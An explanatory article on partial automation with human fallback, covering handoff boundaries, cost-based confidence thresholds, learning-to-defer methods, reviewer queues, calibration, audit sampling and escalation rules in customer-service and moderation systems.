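# Partial automation with human fallback and the quality of human oversight

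## What partial automation with human fallback means

In partial automation with human fallback, an AI system completes some of an organisation's cases and people complete the rest. A bank's telephone assistant reads out balances and passes a disputed payment to an agent. A restaurant's voice system takes a driver's order until it can no longer interpret the speech, and then an employee takes over. The handoff boundary is the rule that decides which cases the AI handles and which go to a person. It can be a timetable, a list of topics, a numerical threshold in software or a customer's demand to speak to somebody, and one organisation may use several.

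Partial automation with human fallback sits between full automation, in which no person backs up the machine, and decision support, in which a person decides every case with the machine's advice. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, observes that people are usually the slowest part of such a system, so they cannot check every output. Partial automation is attractive because it saves human attention, but someone has to choose which outputs people see.

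Call centres, drive-thru restaurants and online platforms all make that choice, but a mistake means something different in each.

In a call centre, a voice or chat assistant handles some of the customers' calls and messages. A wrong answer wastes the customer's time, or loses them money if they act on it. The customer is usually the one who notices the error, sometimes only when the bill arrives. A second call can correct most errors if a person answers. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurant technology, called a small pizzeria to order one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. An AI phone assistant kept insisting on two, however often he corrected it. He found no easy way to reach a person and eventually went to the restaurant himself.

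At a drive-thru, a voice system turns the driver's speech into items on an order. Most mistakes do little harm, unless they add an ingredient the customer is allergic to. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), which used paid shoppers posing as ordinary customers, quotes one who wanted chili with a combo meal, got fries by default from the AI and paid for an extra side. Customers notice such mistakes at the window or after driving away, and the kitchen can remake the food if the car is still there.

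Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, examines the posts, and human moderators see some of them. If the classifier removes a harmless post, its author will probably notice and can appeal, and the platform can restore the post, though late. If the classifier wrongly leaves up a threat, the platform may not learn of it until a reader reports it, and cannot undo the views it has had by then. Punzi and colleagues include posts by people at high risk of harming themselves among those a platform wants to find, and missing one of these may cause harm that cannot be repaired.

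### Four ways of dividing the work

The simplest boundary is a timetable, in which the AI works certain hours or shifts and people work the others, regardless of how hard any particular order is. United Nations University's *When AI Takes Your Order* describes the fast-food chain Taco Bell as moving towards this split, with voice AI at off-peak times and people in the busy hours. Anthony Ha's *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI* (2025) reports that the chain's technology chief, Dane Matthews, wanted to coach each restaurant on when to use the system and when to monitor it closely and step in. DDO Foods, a company that runs Taco Bell restaurants, instead looks forward to help from voice AI during busy and late-night shifts in its *Voice AI in the Drive-Thru*. The first approach aims to protect service when the queue is long, while the second aims to cover for missing staff.

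Work can be divided by type of case. For example, an AI handles simple orders and balance enquiries, while people handle awkward orders and complaints. Somebody or something must identify the type before the work starts, which is difficult because a caller who asks about a balance may turn out to be reporting a fraud.

With a boundary by confidence band, the AI scores each case, and the organisation treats all cases within a given range of scores alike, for example by sending them to a moderator. Punzi and colleagues distinguish two reasons a program might decline to answer. The case may be ambiguous, meaning close to the line between two answers, or novel, meaning unlike anything in the program's training data. Scores capture ambiguity fairly naturally, but novelty is harder to detect, because an ordinary classifier must choose among the answers it has and may give a high score to a case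 quite unlike any it has learned from. The usual remedy is a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

Finally, a person can take over partway through a case the AI has begun. The system may hand over the case when it cannot interpret a request, an employee may step in, or the customer may ask for a person. At the burger chain White Castle, customers can request a human worker at any time, as Kate Taylor reported for WIRED in August 2026.

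Routing sends a case to the AI or to a person before either has worked on it, while escalation passes a case to a person after the AI has started. A customer whose case is escalated has already dealt with the AI and may have found that irritating, and the person who takes over has to find out what has already happened.

### Four jobs under one phrase

"Human in the loop" is the common phrase for any automated process in which a person has some part. It covers at least four different jobs.

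In fallback, a person takes over the case and finishes it. The agent who receives a disputed payment decides what to do about it, and the machine contributes nothing further.

In review, a person checks a decision that the AI has made or proposed, and may overturn it. Punzi and colleagues write this as a function with three inputs (the case, the machine's answer and the reviewer's own expertise) and two possible outputs, accept or reject. Review differs from fallback in that the person sees the machine's answer. This exposes the reviewer to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A small change to what the screen shows can turn one job into the other. A moderator who receives a difficult post with no hint of the classifier's output is a fallback, but becomes a reviewer if the screen also shows a recommendation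 to remove the post.

In live supervision, a person watches the AI handle cases in real time and can step in. The supervisor has to notice a problem without being alerted, within the seconds the case allows.

In an audit, people later check a random sample of the cases that the AI completed alone, called an audit sample, to estimate how often it makes silent errors, which are mistakes that show no sign of trouble. The audit usually comes too late to help the customer affected, but it can lead the organisation to retrain the system or move the handoff boundary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call work on this longer timescale systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs. Review, unlike an audit, covers only the doubtful cases that fall on the human side of the handoff boundary, so reviewers learn very little from it about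 the cases where the AI was confident.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish handover from error detection. In handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. Fallback requires skill at handover, while review and live supervision require skill at error detection. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, an experienced order-taker may handle any customer passed to them but miss a wrong item in an order that somebody else is taking.

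These definitions are harder to apply in some cases. Suppose an employee with a headset is filling drinks and overhears the AI enter a large cola for a driver who asked for a small one. The employee corrects that item, and the AI finishes the order. This situation is fairly ordinary. WIRED found that most chains keep an employee on a headset ready to intervene, and that most drive-thru workers do several things at once. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) describes staff who monitor nearly every order.

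Live supervision is the nearest match, but only if listening was part of the employee's job. Gaube and colleagues insist that human oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation must assign people to it and train them. They allow one person to hold several roles, so an employee who pours drinks can also supervise if assigned to do so. The driver gets the right cola whether or not the employee was assigned to listen, but a manager cannot rely on chance overhearing as a safeguard, because the employee may miss the order when the restaurant is noisy or the ice machine jams. The other terms fit poorly. Fallback would require the employee to take over the order, and escalation would require the system to pass it on. Review would require someone to put a decision in front of the employee for approval, for example if the AI had held the finished order until an employee pressed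 a button, but here the order was still in progress.

### Measuring the division: 100 posts

In a hypothetical example, a platform's classifier gives each of 100 posts a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be hate speech. The platform sets two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.9. It leaves up posts that score below 0.2, removes those above 0.9 and sends the ones in between to a moderator.

| Score | What happens | Posts | Actually hate speech |
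|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.05 | stays up | 60 | 3 |
| about 0.5 | goes to a moderator | 20 | 10 |
| about 0.95 | comes down | 20 | 19 |

The one harmless post among the 20 removals is a false positive, because the classifier wrongly labeled it hateful. The three hateful posts that stayed up are false negatives. Moving a threshold trades one kind of error against the other, or either kind against more work for moderators. The formulas for choosing a threshold depend on how bad each outcome is.

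This classifier is well calibrated, meaning its scores match actual frequencies. Of the posts it scored at 0.95, 19 in 20 were hate speech. If only 14 in 20 had been hate speech, the platform would have removed six harmless posts in every 20 under the same rule, instead of one.

The automation rate is the share of cases that the AI completes with no person involved, here 80 of 100. Punzi and colleagues use the term "coverage" for a similar measure, the share of cases that the machine accepts for prediction. If the author of the wrongly removed post complains and a moderator restores it, the automation rate falls to 79%. The intervention rate, the share of AI-handled cases in which a person steps in, is then one in 80, or 1.25%. The classifier's true error rate on those posts is four in 80, or 5%. The intervention rate is lower because it doesn't include the three mistakes that drew no complaint.

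An audit might find the three errors, but measuring rare silent errors takes a large sample. If an auditor draws 20 posts at random from the 79 that the AI completed alone, the chance of missing all three errors is (59 × 58 × 57) ÷ (79 × 78 × 77), or about 41%.

Both rates also depend on the denominator. Intouch Insight made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The AI handled at least part of the order on 92 visits and completed it alone on 77, which is 64% of all visits but 84% of the orders in which the AI took part. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), citing the trade magazine QSR, gives 40% for mystery-shopper orders at the same three chains, which matches neither share. Without the underlying counts, such a percentage is of little use for comparing systems. The article's headline concerns a different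 chain, where orders that need crew intervention have fallen by half since January. An intervention rate can fall because the machine has improved or because the staff have stopped listening. It can also fall because corrections go unrecorded, as the headset correction of the cola would if the employee made it at the till and nobody logged it.

### The right cases and the right person

Whether partial automation works depends on whether the right cases reach a person and whether that person is able and willing to judge them. Among the 100 posts, all four of the classifier's mistakes fell outside the band that went to moderators, so even a perfect moderator would not have seen them in review. On the 20 posts in the middle, the classifier was no better than a coin toss, so getting those decisions right depended on the moderator.

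*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does most of the task, would undermine that knowledge. Overseers who run out of time or motivation are left rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could change the outcome.

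Human reviewers can have too little time to check each decision. Faas and colleagues gave people trained in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, which allows less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. These were specialists doing a single short exercise, whereas a moderator does comparable work for a whole shift.

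## How confidence thresholds are set

In the earlier example of 100 posts, the platform sent a post to a moderator if it scored between 0.2 and 0.9, but those thresholds were arbitrary. The standard way to choose better ones is to assign a penalty to each outcome and send a case to a person whenever that option has the lowest average penalty.

### Thresholds from costs

The method goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters and published a general form of the rule in 1970. Chow gave the machine the option to reject a case and hand it back without an answer. In the simplest version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries no penalty, and a rejection carries a fixed penalty t. If the machine's best answer has probability q of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − q, so the machine should reject the case whenever 1 − q is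 greater than t. With t at 0.1, it answers only when its best answer is at least 90% likely to be right. Raising t produces fewer rejections and more errors.

Chow counted all errors as equally bad, which rarely suits content moderation. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends the rule to errors with different costs. Suppose that leaving up a post that breaks the rules costs a platform 10 units, removing a harmless post costs 5, and a review costs 0.5. Suppose also, for now, that the moderator never makes a mistake. If p is the probability that a post breaks the rules, the average costs are:

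- leave it up: 10p
- remove it: 5(1 − p)
- send it to a moderator: 0.5

Review costs less than leaving the post up when 0.5 < 10p, which means p is above 0.05, and less than removing it when 0.5 < 5(1 − p), which means p is below 0.90. The platform should therefore review posts with a probability between 0.05 and 0.90 and let the classifier handle the rest. Each end of the band depends on the cost of a review divided by the cost of the error it might prevent. If the cost of a review doubled to 1, the band would shrink to between 0.10 and 0.80.

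A review can also be too expensive to use at all. Without moderators, the platform would switch from leaving posts up to removing them at p = 1/3, where both options have an expected cost of 3.33. A perfect review can save at most that amount, so at any higher price the platform would send no posts to review. Hu gives the general condition that a review must cost less than the product of the two error costs divided by their sum, which here is 50 ÷ 15, or 3.33.

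In practice, the difficult part is estimating the costs. Hu observes that it may be possible to infer the cost of each error from the application, but that the cost of a rejection is generally unknown. In content moderation, that cost includes both the moderator's wage for the minute a review takes, which is easy to look up, and the harm a post does while it waits for review, which is much harder to estimate.

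### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the moderator errs 10% of the time in each direction, leaving up one in ten violations and removing one in ten harmless posts. The average cost of sending a post to review becomes

0.5 + 0.1 × 10p + 0.1 × 5(1 − p) = 1 + 0.5p.

Review is better than leaving the post up when 10p > 1 + 0.5p, so p must be above 1 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.105. It is better than removal when 5(1 − p) > 1 + 0.5p, so p must be below 4 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.727. The same algebra gives the range of p in which review is the best option for other error rates.

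| Moderator's error rate | Review starts at | Review ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.727 |
| 20% | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| 30% | 0.235 | 0.462 |
| 42.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |

A post with p = 0.85 should go to a moderator if that moderator never makes mistakes. If the only moderator available errs 10% of the time, the platform does better to remove the post automatically, because removal costs 0.75 on average and review costs 1.43, including the moderator's mistakes. At an error rate of 42.5%, no post is worth reviewing.

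The right thresholds therefore depend on how good the human reviewer is, and a team that tunes them on the classifier's performance alone is in effect assuming a perfect reviewer. If the moderators later get worse because they are tired or rushed, thresholds that used to be right will send them posts that the classifier would have decided at a lower cost. In the extreme case, where moderators rubber-stamp the classifier's decisions, review adds 0.5 to the cost of every reviewed post and changes no outcome, so no posts should be sent to review.

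### Learning to defer

A single error rate is a crude measure of a person's accuracy, which can vary by type of case. A moderator may be excellent at recognising threats but poor at reading slang from another country. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, trains a program to account for such differences when it decides which cases to pass to a person.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the idea. In their set-up a model either answers a case or passes it to a decision-maker, who may have information that the model lacks. Let s be 0 if the model answers and 1 if it passes. Training minimises the sum, over all the training cases, of

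(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the person's loss),

where a loss is a penalty that grows as an answer gets further from the truth. Chow's approach has the same form, except that a constant takes the place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that rejection with a constant penalty is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on the rare kind that lacks pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's unreliable answer. Conversely, if the doctor is very good, the model should pass cases on even when it is fairly confident.

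Suppose a platform's classifier is right on 70% of sarcastic posts and its moderator on 95%. On posts in a dialect that nobody on the shift knows well, the classifier is right 60% of the time and the moderator 55%. The classifier is less sure about the dialect posts, so a rule that refers the least certain posts to the moderator sends those first, adding five errors for every 100 posts referred. Referring 100 sarcastic posts instead would prevent 25 errors.

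Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this in a more general form. They train two functions together, a classifier h that gives an answer and a rejector r that equals 1 when the case should go to the expert. The loss of the whole system is

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × (1 − r(x)) + ℓ′(x, y, m) × r(x) ],

where x is the case, y the true answer and m the expert's answer, ℓ and ℓ′ are the costs of the classifier's and the expert's decisions, and E denotes the average over cases. The cost ℓ′ can include a charge for the expert's time. If every error costs 1 and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer when the probability that the classifier's top answer is right is no higher than the probability that the expert is right on that case.

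A computer cannot easily minimise this loss directly, because r jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more answer that a neural network can give, alongside the ordinary ones. For each training example the network pays a penalty of

−log a(y) − [m = y] × log a(defer),

where a(·) is the share of probability that the network assigns to an option, and [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the second term vanishes and the network can reduce its penalty only by favouring the correct answer. When the expert was right, it can also do so by deferring. They prove that minimising this penalty leads to the optimal rule, provided the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

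Training both parts together helps most when data are scarce, because the classifier can concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. In an image-recognition test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, the joint method was right on about 70% of images. A method that trained the classifier alone and then compared its confidence with an estimate of the expert's reliability was right on 62%. In a test that used real annotators' answers, the joint method had a smaller advantage, 96.3% against 95.1%, and achieved this by sending nearly half the images to a person, compared with about a fifth for the other method. The test did not count the cost of the person's time, and including a realistic cost could change the ranking.

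The two methods were almost equally accurate on hate speech. Mozannar and Sontag tested them on 24,783 tweets with a simulated expert whose accuracy depended on whether a tweet was in African-American English. When the expert was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, the joint method was right 92.9% of the time and the other method 92.4%. They also measured discrimination as the gap between the two groups of tweets in how often the system wrongly flagged a harmless one. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both groups, but 0.449, about twice the classifier's gap, when the other method combined them. With a different expert, who was less accurate on tweets not in African-American English, the combined gap fell to 0.151. A platform therefore has to measure fairness on the final decisions, because good figures for the classifier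 and the moderators separately do not guarantee it.

Both teams relied largely on simulated people. Madras and colleagues explain that real decision data are hard to obtain and evaluate. To use the method, a platform needs a record of its moderators' decisions on cases where the right answer is known. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people share patterns of error. Pooling eases the data shortage but loses some of the detail about each person's strengths.

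Later research has extended the method to several experts, which suits a call centre with specialist teams. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes this work and points out a theoretical gap in the loss functions built on Mozannar and Sontag's approach. Minimising these losses may fail to find an error-free combination of classifier and router, even when the available models include one.

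### When reviewers are busy

Setting a threshold with a fixed penalty for each human review leaves out the effect on the queue. While a moderator looks at one post, all the others wait longer, so a review causes more delay at a busy hour than at a quiet one. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

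The model divides time into short periods, and a post may arrive in each one. The program has the post's type, meaning the features a classifier can extract, but not how harmful the individual post is. It decides whether to leave the post up or take it down for the time being, whether to admit it to the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer sees next. A review can take several periods, and the number of reviewers changes over time. Reviewers always determine correctly how harmful a post is, and they reverse the first decision if it was wrong. Posts of each type also have a lifetime, after which nobody views them and reviewing them achieves nothing.

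Lykouris and Weng identify two faults in fixed thresholds. First, a threshold based on the average harm of a type of post doesn't account for how much posts within that type vary. Reviewers may do more good on a type that is clearly harmless on average but includes some terrible posts than on a borderline type whose posts are all much alike. Second, fixed thresholds admit the same posts for review whether the queue is empty or overflowing.

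For every new post, their alternative calculates the loss the platform should expect over the post's lifetime if nobody reviews it. It multiplies this loss by a constant and admits the post to the review queue if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting, a proxy for the delay that one more would cause. If the weighted loss is 12, for example, the post joins the queue when 12 or fewer posts of its type are waiting. Otherwise, the machine's decision stands.

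They judge a policy by its regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised plan that knows the arrival rates and staffing in advance. In the worst case, the regret of a fixed-threshold policy grows in proportion to the lifetime of the posts, while the regret of their rule grows with the square root of that lifetime. If posts stayed relevant 100 times as long, the worst-case bound would be 100 times as high for a fixed threshold and about 10 times as high for their rule. They also prove that no deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth.

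In a simulation of 500,000 periods, posts arrived at an average of 0.6 per period, while reviewers could handle 0.45 when fully staffed and only 0.1 during regular shortages. The new rule's regret stayed close to zero. All five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to expected arrivals and staffing but ignored actual queue length.

This result is relevant to real platforms. Lykouris and Weng describe a system, reported in two papers from Meta, that removes posts its models classify as unambiguously harmful and sends others with some predicted severity to reviewers. They interpret this as a policy with two fixed thresholds for admitting posts to review, though Meta's scheduling is more elaborate and ranks waiting posts by factors such as predicted views and severity. They call their own model stylised, and its reviewers never make mistakes.

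*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) studies the same problem in language models. The model drafts an answer to each query with a confidence level, and the system either sends the answer or defers the query to a queue of experts. Each wrong answer sent, each query deferred and each round a query spends waiting adds to the system's total penalty. The paper focuses on learning how accurate the model is at each confidence level and, unlike Lykouris and Weng, does not let the system choose the order of review.

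They prove that the best policy is to defer a query whenever the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

1 − M ÷ c,

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of deferring one more query, including the delay it will cause to others. In their experiments a wrong answer cost 1, an expert 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a query in any round. If nobody ever had to wait, the system should defer queries on which the model is less than 75% accurate. Once waiting counts, their formula puts the threshold at 69% at most, and it falls further as the backlog grows.

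As a result, the same draft answer may go straight to a customer on a busy afternoon but to an expert on a quiet morning. This minimises total cost, but it would be hard to explain to a customer who received a wrong answer. The automation rate can also rise because experts are overloaded, even if the model has not improved. Both models of congestion assume that experts are always right. If experts make more mistakes as the queue lengthens, the argument for sending them less at busy times becomes stronger.

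### Confidence scores that mislead

Every formula so far treats the machine's score as a true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class to compensate. In the cost example, removing a post that scores 0.95 costs 0.25 on average if the classifier is well calibrated. If only 70% of those posts actually break the rules, the average cost rises to 1.50, and even review by the moderator who errs 10% of the time would cost less, at 1.35.

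Calibration is harder for language models because their output is text, and a fluent answer may be unreliable. An operator can prompt the model to include a confidence estimate with its answer. The operator can also generate several answers to the same question and use the share that agree as the confidence score, a method called self-consistency.

Saketos and colleagues measured the second kind of score. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, two small open models from Alibaba, answer each question 20 times, and compared the level of agreement among the answers with their accuracy. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and NuminaMath, and a multiple-choice medical dataset, MedMCQA. The score was informative on mathematics. The smaller model was close to calibrated on GSM8K, while the larger one was right more often than its low scores implied and less often than its high scores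 implied.

The score was nearly useless on the medical questions. Accuracy hardly changed with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A model that has learned something false about a drug can repeat the error in all 20 answers, in which case agreement measures only the model's consistency. Under the costs used in the experiment, the smaller model's accuracy on unanimous answers was just below the level above which the system should never defer.

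Saketos and colleagues also tested a policy that accounted for the queue correctly but treated 90% agreement as 90% accuracy. It did about as well as their main learning algorithm on the mathematics problems, but on the medical questions its regret was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning algorithm they tried. An operator who had checked the agreement score only on mathematics would have had no warning of this, so calibration has to be tested on the kind of case the system will handle.

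These figures show that a high agreement score can be dependable on one subject and badly wrong on another, even within the same model. They should not be applied to the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than either Qwen model. They also don't establish how far to trust a model that says it is 90% sure, because agreement between answers is a different measure from confidence stated in words.

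### The cases nobody checks

An operator could correct misleading scores by comparing them with the correct answers, but people determine those answers only for the cases they review. If moderators review only posts that score between 0.2 and 0.9, the platform collects thousands of human labels for that range and none outside it. Because of this selective-label problem, the classifier's confident mistakes never appear in the accuracy figures or in the data used to retrain it, and complaints reveal only some of them.

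Lykouris and Weng built an example in which this fails completely. A platform receives text posts, half of which are harmful, and videos, 95% of which are harmful. The program starts with full information about the text posts and none about the videos. It uses a standard technique called optimism, which assumes that reviewing unfamiliar cases will be valuable and so normally leads a program to gather data on them. But text posts stay relevant 96 times as long as videos, so the queue of text posts is always longer and the scheduler always picks from it. Almost certainly, no reviewer ever sees a video. Without labels, the program's estimate of how harmful videos are stays at zero, and it leaves them all up.

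One solution is to reserve a priority place in the human reviewers' queue for a post whose type the program cannot yet classify with confidence. Only one such post may wait at a time, so this takes up little of the reviewers' capacity. In a simulation with harmful videos, the program with the reserved place soon learned to classify them as harmful, while the one without it never did.

Saketos and colleagues found a related problem. If the first few expert checks at some confidence level happen to confirm the model's answers, a program that uses the simple average will rate the model as very accurate at that level and stop deferring such queries. This cuts off the evidence that could correct the estimate. Their algorithm instead uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises only as checked cases accumulate, so three correct answers out of three do not count as 100% accuracy.

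Both remedies direct reviews to cases where the program is still uncertain, and the extra reviews taper off once its confidence is high. This is efficient if the correct decisions stay the same over time, which both papers assume. In moderation they often change. Punzi and colleagues note that platforms often update their guidelines and that the same message may need moderation at one time and not at another. A classifier may therefore become wrong about a phrase it used to classify correctly, while its confidence remains high.

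For an audit sample, the operator selects cases regardless of their confidence score, so a confident mistake is as likely to be included as any other case. The operator can also add the sample's labels to the training data. If the operator checked one case in 1,000, each checked case should count 1,000 times in training, so that the sample represents all the cases nobody checked.

The necessary size of the sample depends on its purpose. To have a good chance of finding out that a problem exists, the operator needs to see at least one error. If the silent error rate is e, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times. For a 1% rate, that chance falls below 5% at n = 299. To estimate the rate within a margin of d, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

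n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) ÷ d².

| Purpose | True silent error rate | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one error | 1% | 299 |
| 95% chance of seeing at least one error | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Estimate within 1 percentage point | 5% | 1,825 |
| Estimate within 0.2 percentage points | 1% | 9,508 |

The required sample size barely depends on how many cases the AI completes, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. At 0.5 units per review, checking 1,825 posts costs about 913 units whether the platform handles 100,000 posts a day or 100 million. Audits are therefore much more expensive relative to volume for a small operation than for a large one. A restaurant that takes 200 orders a day would have to check every order for more than nine days to reach 1,825.

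The calculation assumes that auditors are always right, and even a modest auditor error rate changes the result greatly. Suppose the true silent error rate is 1%, and the auditors err 10% of the time in each direction. They correctly flag 0.9% of the sample as errors, but they also flag a tenth of the correct decisions, which is another 9.9%. The measured error rate is therefore 10.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the auditors' own mistakes. An operator who knows the auditors' error rate exactly can correct for it, but then needs 5,783 cases to estimate the true rate within one percentage point, compared with 381 if the auditors were perfect. It usually makes more sense to have a second person check every case that the first auditor flags, without seeing the first verdict. If the two make their mistakes independently, this cuts the false alarms from 9.9% of the sample to about 1%. That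 is still as large as the true error rate, so an experienced judge needs to settle the remaining disputes.

Operators can also sample more cases at scores where the findings could change the handoff threshold. With the moderator who errs 10% of the time, review starts at 0.105, so the classifier leaves up posts that score 0.08. If an audit finds that 12% of those posts break the rules, the average loss is 1.20 for leaving one up and 1.06 for reviewing it, so the platform should lower its threshold to include them. It still needs some random checks at every other score, including the lowest, where most posts are harmless and a new kind of violation can go unnoticed the longest.

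## Boundaries set by type of request, time of day or customer demand

Many organisations use a written rule rather than a confidence score to decide when the AI hands off to a person. A rule might let the AI answer questions about opening hours but send fraud and any refund above $250 to a person. The reasoning about costs behind the threshold formulas can also justify these rules, though they look crude by comparison.

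Suppose an AI decides refund requests correctly 98% of the time, whatever the amount. A wrong decision costs the shop the value of the order, and a person who never errs costs $5 per request. On an order worth V, the AI's average loss is 0.02 × V, which exceeds $5 when V is above $250. A shop that knows only the AI's overall accuracy can therefore send requests above $250 to a person, leave the rest to the AI, and ignore the scores.

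Some types of request, such as threats or medical questions, always go to a person because mistakes on them cost much more. If a mistake costs 1,000 units and a person's time costs 0.5, the AI should answer only when its chance of error is below 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the AI meets this threshold, an operator would have to check about 6,000 such cases and find no errors. Few operators can do that for rare and dangerous requests, so it is easier to send them all to a person.

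Some organisations list the request types that the AI may handle alone. In *The contact center crossroads*, Blackader, Buesing and colleagues (2025) found that 50 to 60% of customer interactions at more than 30 organisations were still simple transactions. Arlington County, Virginia, built its list from what callers asked for, as Kane describes in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. For about 30 days, an Amazon system answered the non-emergency line at the county's emergency call centre and asked callers why they were ringing. Staff grouped phrases with the same meaning and wrote a procedure for each common reason, such as storm damage or a towed car.

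The system now compares a caller's words with those phrases. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm the subject, offers to text a link to the right web page, and ends the call after sending it. A caller who answers no, or opts out later, joins the queue for a call-taker. The confirmation question lets callers correct a wrong guess about the type of request before the system acts on it.

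### One system, step by step

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, publishes detailed instructions for Fin, its AI agent. Suppose a customer writes to a shop about an $800 order.

A shop that uses Fin may set escalation rules based on the order total, the topic, the detected sentiment, or whether the customer is a VIP. If the shop sets a $500 limit, Fin passes conversations about larger orders to a person.

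The shop can also write instructions in ordinary language, called escalation guidance. In one of Intercom's examples, Fin must escalate at once if a customer asks for personal advice on medical, legal or financial matters. Fin applies only one such instruction per conversation, the highest on the shop's list that matches. If "offer a person to anyone who is upset" is listed above the medical instruction, an upset customer who asks about a dose may get only an offer when the shop wanted an immediate transfer.

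If none of the shop's written instructions apply, Fin follows its default behaviour. It transfers a customer who clearly asks for a person. It offers a transfer instead if the customer seems angry, repeats the same thing across three turns, types only "agent" or "support", or asks for a person straight after Fin's greeting. It makes this offer once per conversation.

After the decision to escalate, a separate workflow determines where the case goes. The shop can send refund disputes to one team, open a ticket for bug reports, or collect more details first. Fin also logs one of 15 reasons for each escalation and the rule that caused it.

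Some of these rules may not work as intended. A rule that applies when "sentiment is negative" depends on a program to detect the sentiment, and the program can be wrong. Written guidance depends on how a language model interprets it, and Intercom warns that Fin may not obey an instruction to withhold a transfer from a customer who clearly asks for one. Escalation rules that businesses created before October 20, 2026 also do not apply to phone calls until somebody adds the voice channel, so a shop could have a working fraud rule in chat and none on the telephone.

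Klaviyo, another software company, describes a stricter design in *How to configure escalation rules*. Its system checks a customer's message against the rules before the AI writes a reply and, if the message matches a rule, sends the customer straight to a person. The rules can add handoffs but can't prevent them.

### What travels with the case

Cole (2026), in *Is Your AI Escalation Strategy Breaking Customer Trust?*, recommends that the person who takes over should receive the transcript, the customer's intent and a list of what the AI has already tried. Systems do not always supply this information. When Intercom's Fin escalates a conversation to another company's software, the notification Intercom specifies contains the conversation and customer IDs, a status, a time and sometimes a reason. The receiving company has to match the conversation ID to a transcript itself. In a version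 of Fin for platforms without an Intercom inbox, Intercom does not pass on the "context" field. Fin closes the conversation, and the platform has to find a person to help the customer.

Call centres distinguish a warm transfer, in which the first agent briefs the second before leaving, from a cold transfer, in which the customer is placed in the next queue without a briefing. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers and found that they preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. They assume in their model that chatbots can make only cold transfers. A transcript on the agent's screen falls somewhere between the two, since it saves the customer from repeating everything only if the agent has time to read it.

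An AI can also prepare a case before passing it on. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff*, a guide to the company's voice agent, suggests having the AI verify the caller's account or open a support case first. This saves staff time, but the caller waits longer to reach a person.

*Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (2022) proposes a design in which each question joins the human operator's queue on arrival and moves up while a virtual agent tries to answer it. If the virtual agent fails, the customer is no further back in the queue than if they had gone straight to the operator.

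### Nights and busy lines

On the national telephone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, automated services generally run around the clock, while employees answer from 8 am to 7 pm on weekdays, about a third of the week. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), callers can use automation to verify their benefits, replace a Medicare card, check a claim or request certain forms. A chatbot also answers 74 common questions. Callers with other problems cannot reach an employee outside staffed hours.

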